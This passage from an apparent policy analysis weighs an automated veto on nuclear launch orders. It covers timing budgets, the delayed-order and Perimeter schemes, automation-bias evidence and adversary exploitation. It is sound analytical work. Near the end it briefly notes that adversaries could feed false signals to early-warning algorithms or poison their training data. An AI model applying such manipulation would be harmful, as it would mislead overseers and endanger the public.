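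A veto would have only one chance to stop a particular mistaken order, so single-try accuracy is the better estimate of the share of such orders it would stop. The lower score matters because designers have to predict that result from tests on other cases. Among the 12 best models, most groups that contained errors had them on only one of the four variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each variant six times, so a model could give 18 correct answers across three variants and still fail the fourth. A veto could likewise pass many drills and then fail on an alarm that looked almost the same to its designers.

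Adding a second model may help less than expected. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so two models from different companies, each with a veto, could miss the same false alarm. The models also sometimes overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of a question. A model making the equivalent error in missile warning would recognise the pattern of a textbook attack and ignore the one sign that it was an exercise.

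These percentages are not estimates of a veto's error rate. The researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A warning system would receive mostly numerical data, and its designers could test it on a much narrower task, but with far fewer realistic cases.

The best models were at least as accurate as people. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions and were right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then dropped questions that two or more of the four had failed, along with others that had flaws. On the 136 that remained, people were right 91 per cent of the time. People and models made different errors. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and better on counting objects, where the models were weak. An officer and a model that could each request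 a hold might therefore catch more false alarms than two officers or two models. They would lose much of that advantage if both saw only the same false data, as in 1979.

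## Would a delay leave enough time to retaliate?

A veto that recognises false alarms well can still do harm if it is too slow. Launch under attack has a deadline, so each minute the system holds an order leaves leaders one minute less to decide. How much this matters depends on how long the attacking missiles take to arrive and which weapons the president wants to use.

### A time budget for launch under attack

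The time budget starts with the missile's flight time, which Sankaran puts at eight to 35 minutes. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a paper on weapons that briefly enter orbit before descending on their targets, gives a timeline for the first part. Satellites detect the launch after about one minute, and by minute four the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that there is a threat to North America. Radars confirm an ordinary missile attack at about minute ten.

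Launching the reply also takes time. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a 1975 report by the think tank RAND, which found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That figure is old. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, give a minimum launch sequence of five minutes, which would add two minutes to every case below. With the longer figure, a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before they are lost has a deadline of

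latest decision = flight time − 7 minutes − length of the hold

For a 30-minute flight, the deadline is minute 23 without a hold and minute 18 with a five-minute hold. The table shows how long the conference call, briefing and decision can take in total.

| Flight time | Counting from | No hold | 30-second hold | Two-minute hold | Five-minute hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 minutes | Radar confirmation (minute 10) | 18 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 16 minutes | 13 minutes |
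| 30 minutes | Radar confirmation (minute 10) | 13 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 15 minutes | First confidence report (minute 4) | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute too late |
| 8 minutes | First confidence report (minute 4) | 3 minutes too late | 3.5 minutes too late | 5 minutes too late | 8 minutes too late |

Even in the long-flight cases, the president has only part of this time to decide, because officers need some of it to make contact and explain the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three at best. The estimates may differ mainly because Lewis counts only the time for weighing the options. By Lewis's estimate, a 30-second hold would still leave some time to decide,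 but a two-minute hold would take most or all of the president's time. A five-minute hold would rule out launch under attack unless another step became shorter.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the same region. With 15 minutes' warning, the president would have to decide before radar confirmed the attack. With eight minutes' warning, silo-based missiles could not launch before being hit, even without a delay.

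An attacker might aim its fastest weapons at the president rather than the silos. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, identifies a cruise missile or glide vehicle aimed at the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. Even if slower missiles were also heading for the silos, the president would have to give an order before the faster weapon arrived. If that weapon takes eight minutes and the first confidence report comes at minute four, the president has four minutes to give the order. A five-minute hold that began at minute seven would still be running when Washington was destroyed. Retaliation would then depend on whether a command post elsewhere already had the order, and on whether the hold ended in release or cancellation.

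According to the Nautilus Institute (2026), a US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning allows some false warnings at the regional level when flight times are short, to gain time for alerts. A false alert to troops does far less harm than a mistaken launch, but the instruction shows how little time there is for another check.

Shorter holds fit more easily into the time available but give less protection against mistaken orders. If the president gives an order at minute six, a 30-second or two-minute hold ends before radar results arrive at minute ten, while a five-minute hold lasts until minute 11. Under the earlier model, in which doubtful alarms take 3.5 minutes on average to clear, the three holds would stop 13, 44 and 76 per cent of mistaken orders. Radars would not confirm an orbital weapon until minute 15, after even the five-minute hold had ended. A hold that ended as soon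 as radar results arrived would waste less time than one of fixed length, but it would still need a time limit in case they never arrived.

### Checks that run alongside the decision

A check need not begin when the president gives the order. If H is the time the human steps take and C is the time the check takes, then

check after the order: total time = H + C

check alongside the human steps: total time = the larger of H and C

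Suppose the human steps take 15 minutes and the check takes three. If the check starts after the order, the total is 18 minutes. If it starts with the first confidence report, it finishes while officers are still assembling the conference, and the total stays at 15.

A parallel check delays an order only when it flags a problem. If it wrongly flags one valid order in 20 and each flag causes a five-minute hold, the average delay is 15 seconds. But the average is a poor guide to the danger, because 19 of the 20 orders aren't delayed at all and the other is held for the full five minutes.

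Software can test whether the warning is real before the president decides, but it has to wait for the order to check whether the chosen plan targets the country that attacked. That comparison should take a computer only seconds if it has already done the rest of the work. The software also has to take in new evidence as it arrives, because an alarm that seemed doubtful at minute five may be well supported at minute ten.

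Human deliberation leaves room for this arrangement. Chambers and colleagues argue that officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, rather than moving straight from warning to options to launch, as is usually assumed. A finding about the warning could therefore be useful at several points.

The software helps most when it quickly shows that an alarm is false. If it discovers at minute five that a training tape is feeding the warning computer, and officers confirm this, leaders no longer face a deadline for retaliating. If the attack is real, the software delays retaliation only if it objects. Sankaran's proposed algorithm would help identify false alarms quickly, although he expects AI to make the existing warning process only slightly faster.

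According to Chambers and colleagues, even a perfect detector would gain only seconds or minutes in a large missile attack, because the missiles' flight time limits the time available. They suggest prioritizing fewer false alarms over slightly earlier warning. Hays writes that clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences with more people. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that cutting steps to save time can also remove safeguards, so the benefit depends on which steps the software replaces.

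Software might save more time before a missile launch than after one. Chambers and colleagues expect better intelligence on an enemy's preparations to add more decision time than better missile sensors would. Officials could start developing options earlier, and a false alarm at that stage would lead to extra planning rather than a launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* is cautious about using machine learning for this because there are no data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Software could report unusual activity but could not reliably interpret it.

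Rehearsal can also save minutes. Senior advisers rarely practise nuclear decisions, and Chambers and colleagues rank better preparation and procedures as the improvements with the most benefit for the least cost. A team that knows the procedure could use the time it saves for a hold.

### Which forces can wait?

The limited time to retaliate matters mainly for missiles in silos, because the United States can detect an attack on them but cannot move them out of the way. Chambers and colleagues see little pressure to launch if the attack threatens only a few silos, since hundreds of other missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add that successive administrations have had a policy not to rely on launch under attack for deterrence.

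Some silo-based missiles might also survive if the United States waited. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis in which the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would by then be empty. If these results are right, a false stop would weaken the American response but not prevent it.

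Submarines on patrol can wait much longer because an enemy cannot easily find them. A hold of five minutes, or even several hours, would probably do little to reduce their ability to retaliate, as long as an order could still reach them. Bombers are in between. They can leave a threatened base and be called back later, but the United States does not normally keep them on alert. A launch hold should not delay an order for bombers to take off, because taking off protects them without committing them to an attack.

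For submarines and surviving missiles, the greater danger is that nobody will be left to send the order. A president who expects to die or lose communications may feel pressure to act at once, even though most of the weapons are safe. In *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, Ford proposes reducing this pressure with command systems that are more likely to survive. Leaders could then credibly wait out an attack and would have less reason to launch on a warning. These systems would also make a hold safer.

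A leader who orders the first use of nuclear weapons usually faces no deadline from incoming warheads. According to Chambers and colleagues, the most likely case for an American nuclear response is a regional war in which an enemy has already used nuclear weapons. The president might then have hours or days to respond, so a five-minute hold would hardly matter.

The exception is when a president might want to destroy enemy missiles that seem about to launch, or mobile launchers that are leaving their base and will soon be hard to find. Chambers and colleagues put the time available at minutes or hours, and a hold could mean losing the targets. A mistake would also be more likely, because the evidence about an enemy's intentions would often be ambiguous. A check based on radar confirmation would not help, because no missiles would be in flight.

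### Winnefeld's delayed order

Holds of a few minutes are meant to fit a check into the existing deadline. Winnefeld's "decide under attack" would instead let the president give an order within the deadline and correct it afterwards. The response would come from submarines, bombers that had taken off immediately, and any silo missiles that survived. These forces would attack after a few hours unless the president had cancelled the order, even if the president had died. A president who was certain of the attack could still launch immediately.

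The option would affect each of his four cases differently:

- **False alarm, no launch.** The president no longer has to choose between an immediate launch and doing nothing.
- **Real attack, immediate launch.** The president keeps this choice. A delayed order would also allow a change of plan once the damage was known, provided the president and the command system survived.
- **Real attack, no launch because of uncertainty.** At present there may be no order when the warheads land, and Winnefeld expects it to be very difficult to get one from a successor. With the delayed order, the forces already have their instructions.
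- **False alarm, launch.** The president can still cancel a delayed order once the expected time of impact passes without an explosion.

With this option, the president also does not have to decide seven minutes before the silos are hit, because the plan does not depend on launching the missiles in them. The order only has to reach the forces before the president dies or loses contact. In the eight-minute case, the deadline is still very short but no longer impossible to meet.

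A delayed order goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, which is the opposite of a block. Let O be the president's order, X a cancellation and R the release of a block:

delayed order: launch = O and not X

block: launch = O and R

If communications fail, neither X nor R arrives, so the delayed strike goes ahead and the blocked one does not. The delay is better if an attack has cut the links, and the block is better if the alarm was false and the links failed for another reason.

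Winnefeld accepts the risk that the scheme could cause a mistaken launch. This would happen if a false alarm led to a delayed order and then either the president became incapacitated with no successor available or the whole command system failed in peacetime. He considers this coincidence far less likely than a president being unsure in the vital minutes, which he had seen in many exercises.

A false warning and a communications failure may not be independent. Falcone and colleagues, who support the scheme, describe an adversary that plants a convincing false signal in several warning systems and then disrupts communications. They reply that the delay would give officials time to find other channels, which would still be intact because no warheads had landed. This is a good answer for land bases and command centers but a weaker one for submarines, because a cancellation has to reach every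 submarine that received the order.

A president might also give a delayed order more readily than an immediate one. In the earlier invented example, the leader launched in response to one in 100 serious false alarms. If the leader gave a delayed order in response to one in five, cancellation would have to fail less than 5 per cent of the time (0.01/0.2) for the scheme to reduce mistaken launches. The true failure rate could be far lower, but it would have to include failures anywhere in the chain from the president to the last submarine.

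Winnefeld would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who is certain, and values silo missiles partly because they make it possible. Falcone and colleagues want to replace launch under attack, arguing that having the option pressures the president to hurry. Chambers and colleagues want to keep prompt launch because they think it helps deter a large attack. They also reject physical changes that would take hours or days to reverse, since both sides might race to restore their forces in a crisis. Their objection to giving up prompt launch would apply to a compulsory hold long enough to rule it out, but not to Winnefeld's optional delay.

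### Perimeter as a way of buying time

The Soviet Union may have tried to solve the same problem with a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes how it reportedly worked. Leaders would activate it in a crisis. Sensors would then look for light, radiation, shock waves and pressure changes from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system would check its links to the General Staff, the military high command. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

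According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter was meant to influence their own leaders. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch on an ambiguous warning. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, because the officers in the bunker could still respond if the attack proved real. This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret from the Americans, even though a secret system could not deter them. Winnefeld's option would also let a leader wait by assuring retaliation, but he wants adversaries to know that it exists.

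The two schemes would guard against different mistakes. Winnefeld's requires a presidential order, while Perimeter's officers could retaliate without a specific order to do so. But Perimeter waited for evidence of a nuclear explosion, so a false report of missiles in flight would not have been enough to set it off.

Perimeter's drawbacks are more serious. It bypassed the normal chain of command and gave a few officers the power to start a massive launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that dead-hand systems could make an accident more likely to cause a catastrophe. For example, an accidental explosion at a weapons base during a communications failure might look like the start of an attack. Perimeter was also designed to help start a launch, which veto-only automation must never do.

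There is little evidence that the Soviet system gave leaders more time to decide. Former officials disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever put it into service and how much of it was automatic. They explain why it might have reassured a leader, but they describe no case in which a leader waited because of it.

A designer could borrow Perimeter's explosion sensors without its transfer of authority. Winnefeld's delayed strike would then go ahead only if the president had ordered it, nobody had cancelled it, and sensors had detected a nuclear explosion on American or allied territory (N):

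launch = O and N and not X

The sensors could block a launch but not start one. They would prevent the mistaken launch that Winnefeld concedes is possible, in which a false alarm leads to an order that nobody can cancel. The United States already has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, mostly aboard GPS satellites, but Hays warns that their modernisation has lagged and that they could become a weak link. If an attack disabled the sensors, or the forces could not receive their data, requiring their confirmation would block a valid retaliation.

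## How would crews and leaders treat an automated veto in a crisis?

The time a hold creates is useful only if people leave the hold in place when it is right and end it when it is wrong. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether they would. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, because its integration into nuclear systems has barely begun. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, fighter aircraft, a nuclear power station and laboratory experiments.

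### Obeying a wrong veto and overriding a right one

People can err by obeying an automated veto that blocks a valid order or by overriding one that blocks a mistaken launch. Automation bias is the tendency to obey a machine without checking it enough. Researchers call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it.

Both errors have contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, two accidents with American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated identification aid and partly to a practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says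 the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

A veto can also mislead people when it does nothing, as the second row of the table shows.

| What the machine does | If the order is mistaken | If the order is valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops the order | People who override the stop cause a mistaken launch | People who obey the stop delay or prevent retaliation |
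| Stays silent | People who hear silence as approval become more confident in a false alarm | People who wait for a clearance waste time |

How people respond to a warning system depends partly on the errors they have seen it make. Frequent false alarms make them respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. Missed warnings make them keep checking the raw data even when the system reports no problem. False alarms can have both effects, because people who have seen many of them may stop trusting the system altogether.

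A designer can reduce false stops by requiring stronger evidence before the machine acts, but the machine will then miss more mistaken orders. In most fields, users learn from daily experience which error is more common, but a president might never see a launch veto act outside an exercise.

### Warnings that doctors override

Prescribing software interrupts doctors to warn them about dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 per cent. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90 per cent.

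If people overrode a launch veto as often as doctors override warnings, a veto that recognised 80 per cent of mistaken orders would stop only 16 per cent of them. But many of the medical overrides are reasonable. As *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, a doctor may override a warning because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3 per cent to more than 90 per cent in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well doctors judge the warnings.

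The more serious problem is that repeated false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes. Alerts are frequent enough for this to happen. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which critical-care patients generated about 100 alerts a day. The benefit to patients is also uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that the alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted.

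Alert fatigue of this kind is unlikely to affect a president, who would see very few stops. It could affect warning teams if software flagged each first-level conference, since they held up to 255 a year in the period Barrett and colleagues studied. Doctors who override a warning often say they will monitor the patient, and they can then stop the drug if something goes wrong, but leaders cannot recall a missile after launching it.

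### A nearly absolute stop on two drugs

A stop that is harder to override changes behaviour more, but it can block treatment that a patient needs. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested such a stop in two Philadelphia hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007, and published the results in 2010. The stop applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

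*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned the clinician about the risk, as was already the hospitals' practice. In the other group, the software blocked the second drug and displayed a message calling the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering on the screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the on-screen option for only seven alerts. The university's health system, Penn Medicine, called the override method "deliberately inconvenient".

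The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 57 per cent of 194 alerts in the group with the stop, compared with 14 per cent of the 148 orders in the control group that would have set off an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the groups still differed at the end.

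The stop also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the stop from the control group, because it was so sure the stop would work.

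The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so the four delays affected about one patient in 13. The researchers did not examine how much bleeding the stop prevented, so the trial did not establish whether it did more harm than good.

A telephone call could have ended each of these delays, but nobody used this override in time, which is the detail most relevant to a launch veto. Hospital staff have many patients and can lose track of one order for days, whereas everyone in the command center would be concentrating on a single order. But they would have only minutes, and could lose them all just finding out why the order had stopped and who was allowed to release it.

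### How fighter pilots came to accept an automatic pull-up

American fighter pilots accepted a system that briefly takes over their aircraft. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects that an F-16 is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved.

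The designers of an Air Force system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground ranked avoiding a collision third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, according to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards the ground, pull up at the limit of their comfort, and rate their anxiety at that moment. The resulting system acts when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Pilots told the researchers that it never acts sooner than they would.

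Earlier systems had mostly given warnings, which were prone to false alarms. A warning was also useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot might not recognise the warning or might respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

Pilots at first met the replacement with "fierce resistance" despite the lives it might save, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Koltai and colleagues found that some people in the Air Force believed such crashes weeded out weak pilots. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and two arrows on their display that moved together as it prepared to act. The pull-up was familiar because it matched their training. Koltai and colleagues add that pilots were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented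 it.

These were test pilots with experience of the program, so they may have been more favourable than other pilots. However, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that they also generally received Auto-GCAS well and trusted it.

The developers of a launch veto could copy parts of this process. They could put experienced officers through simulated alarms, ask at what point each would want a hold, and set the software accordingly. They could also have the system warn officers when a hold was becoming likely, as the arrows do for pilots.

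The aircraft system's test record would be much harder to match for a nuclear veto. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, they rule out a failure rate above about one in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. The system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain, so engineers can produce as many realistic cases as their flight budget allows, but they cannot do the same with surprise nuclear attacks.

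The designers' priorities would also have a different effect in a launch veto. Putting "do not impede" ahead of "avoid collision" is like putting positive control ahead of negative control. That ranking works in an F-16 because the pilots who need help are usually unconscious or disoriented, and an alert pilot would already have pulled up. But a president misled by a realistic false alarm is alert, as are the officers, who may have been misled too. A veto that acted only when experienced officers would also have stopped the order would cause little resentment, but it would miss the false alarms that had convinced those officers.

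### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, trained operators overrode an automatic safety system that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position.

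About two minutes after the accident began, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. Within minutes the operators shut one pump down and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They did this because a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and their training had stressed the danger of letting it fill completely. But the level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank, while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The core overheated and partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

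The operators had evidence that the pumps were adding too much water, and their training had prepared them for that danger. They were not careless or hostile to automation. Officers who see convincing signs of an attack on their screens would also have evidence that a hold was wrong, and their training emphasises the danger of failing to respond in time. They might override the hold for reasons that seemed just as good.

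Time pressure does not fully explain the error, since the valve stayed open for more than two hours before a newly arrived supervisor suggested closing a backup valve. He may have found the first diagnosis easier to question because he had not taken part in it. A launch hold could give a similar role to an officer who had not helped assess the attack, but that officer would have only minutes to understand the situation.

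After the accident, US regulators told operators to leave the emergency pumps running until specific readings showed it was safe to stop them. The rules for a launch veto could likewise specify the evidence that justifies an override, such as separate reports of missiles from radar and infrared sensors. Writing these rules would be harder than for a reactor, where engineers can calculate when the core has enough water. If an attack had destroyed the radar, officers would need a rule for overriding the veto without it.

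### What the automation-bias experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten attempts, each limited to seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the person then saw advice attributed to an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

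People with the least background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience combined) had an estimated 20 per cent probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

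Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer, and only when the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Share of all cases in which the AI disagreed | Cadets | Public |
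| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

These percentages understate both errors, because each is a share of all disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed 8 per cent of the wrong advice and the public 18 per cent. They give no such estimate for right advice, but both groups must have rejected well over half of it, since the AI was wrong in a large share of the disagreements.

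If officers treated a launch veto in the same way, they would be much more likely to override a correct stop than to obey a wrong one. That would protect the ability to retaliate but remove most of the veto's benefit. The comparison is loose, however, because the participants had looked at the aircraft themselves and had little reason to think the AI had better information, whereas a warning system may have data that no officer has examined. The participants also faced no real consequences, and they could reject the AI's advice by keeping their first answer, while officers would have to take deliberate action to override an automatic hold.

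The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot prove it because the cadets were also better at the task (77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the public) and took the survey three years later. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference.

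### The warning officer

In nearly all of a warning officer's experience with the machine, it would have correctly labeled alarms as false. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. After years of correct labels, an officer might also believe the machine when it labeled a real attack as a false alarm.

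Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a machine that reports an attack and not question it. A system designed to find false alarms reduces that danger, but it could also wrongly reassure crews that a real attack is a false alarm.

Training could expose officers to both errors by including simulated attacks that the software wrongly labels as false. Officers would then practise finding the mistake instead of just acknowledging the label. They should not know in advance that the software will be wrong. The safest way to run such exercises would be on equipment with no connection to the live warning system, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979. But officers would then know that they were in an exercise, so they might behave differently than in a real alarm.

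Fear of blame could lead an officer either to keep a hold or to override it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. An officer might therefore prefer to leave the hold in place. But if the job is defined as passing on every credible warning, leaving it in place may look like failing to do the job. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine will have to explain why they overrode a recorded hold, while one who obeys it can blame the software. Clear rules about who is responsible for an override would reduce this pressure but could not remove it.

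### The launch crew

A launch crew would see a veto only if it acted at or near the missiles. If the veto held an order in the command center, no order would reach the crew. The crew could not judge whether the veto was right, because they do not see the warning data.

Crews' response to a veto would depend mainly on their checklist. Most would probably wait if the checklist called for it, but if the listed step was to clear equipment faults and continue, they might treat the veto as a fault. The console would have to show clearly whether a hold was deliberate or the device was broken, and crews would need to practise responding to both. If every hold in training ended with a launch, crews would learn to treat holds as obstacles to remove.

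Crews would probably lean towards overriding a veto for fear of blame, because letting a valid order lapse would mean failing at their central task. The dispute over whether Minuteman launch codes were once set to eight zeros also suggests that commanders might weaken an unwelcome veto long before any crew had to decide whether to obey it.

### The head of state

A president would have the most authority over the veto and probably the least practice with it, since even senior advisers rarely rehearse nuclear decisions. A president might first encounter a real hold through an officer's summary during a frightening telephone call. The aircraft experiment is no basis for predicting the response, because it didn't test leaders or decisions with real consequences.

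A president might react to an automated hold by doing nothing, in which case the hold's default would decide the outcome. In the driving experiment *Do you trust me?*, participants spent a couple of hours in a car that seemed to drive itself, and then the car made a sudden evasive manoeuvre. Most people did not intervene. The researchers interpret this as trust, though they did not measure trust directly, and surprise could produce the same behaviour. A president would have longer to react than a driver but would be facing an unfamiliar machine.

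Fear of blame could also make a president reluctant to override a stop. If the president did so and the alarm proved false, the public would know that he or she had launched despite the system's stop. But a president who believed that warheads were minutes away might be more afraid of failing to respond. Political leaders might also want such a system so that they could attribute a delay to it instead of defending the delay as their own choice.

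An automated veto may be more dangerous when it flags no problem than when it flags one. If the president asks whether the software has found a problem and an officer accurately answers that it has not, the answer can sound like confirmation that the attack is real. Automation bias includes such errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. The West Point experiment could not test for them because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

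If the machine doesn't flag an alarm as false, its silence is evidence of a real attack, but the strength of that evidence depends on which false alarms the machine can recognise. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by the chance of silence in a real attack divided by the chance of silence in a false alarm. In the earlier invented example, the machine recognised 77 per cent of all false alarms but only 25 per cent of the realistic ones. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of real attacks, and the president initially considers an attack as likely as not. For a typical alarm, silence multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.23 and raises the probability of an attack to about 81 per cent. For a realistic alarm, it multiplies them by only 0.95/0.75, and the probability rises to about 56 per cent. A president who relied on the machine's overall test score would therefore be far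 too confident about realistic alarms, the cases that matter most. If the software had crashed or had not finished checking, its silence would not be evidence of an attack.

Officers could reduce this error by always reporting the software's silence together with which checks it had completed, which were still running, and how often it had missed realistic false alarms in tests. The cadets responded to information about testing, which gives some reason to think that people would take these details into account. But the cadets received that information in a single sentence before an easy task, while a president would have to absorb it along with the attack assessment and the strike options.

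## How might an adversary exploit or misread an automated veto?

A state planning a nuclear attack wants above all to prevent retaliation, which an automated veto could block. An attacker who could trigger the veto, or make it mistake a real attack for a false alarm, would have less retaliation to fear.

### An old objection to stop devices

American missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can detonate remotely if a missile goes off course, but operational nuclear missiles do not. According to the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Strategic Air Command refused to add such a device because it feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight.

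Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that designers could prevent an enemy from triggering the destruct system. Each missile would respond only to its own secret random number. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so an enemy with 100 guesses would have about a one in 43 million chance of finding it. Splitting each code between several centres would make it harder to steal. Frankel conceded that nobody can rule out espionage, and quoted McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

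To get closer to that assurance, Frankel suggested that the system play one role in peacetime and crises and another in wartime. If that means switching it off in wartime, it would protect against unauthorised launches better than mistaken ones. Leaders who believe a false alarm think that a war has begun, so they would switch off the veto just when they needed it.

Secret codes protect only against forged commands. If a veto judges evidence, an enemy could mislead it without knowing any code. Horowitz warns that adversaries might feed false signals to early-warning algorithms or corrupt their training data.

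The US military already accepts some of this risk. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make inhibiting a launch far easier than enabling one. But several Minuteman crews can override one crew's inhibit command, and that command affects only one squadron, whereas a veto on the president's order could affect the whole force.

### What an attacker would have to believe

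A veto makes a first strike more attractive only if the attacker holds several linked beliefs. The table shows how each belief applies to three strengths of veto.

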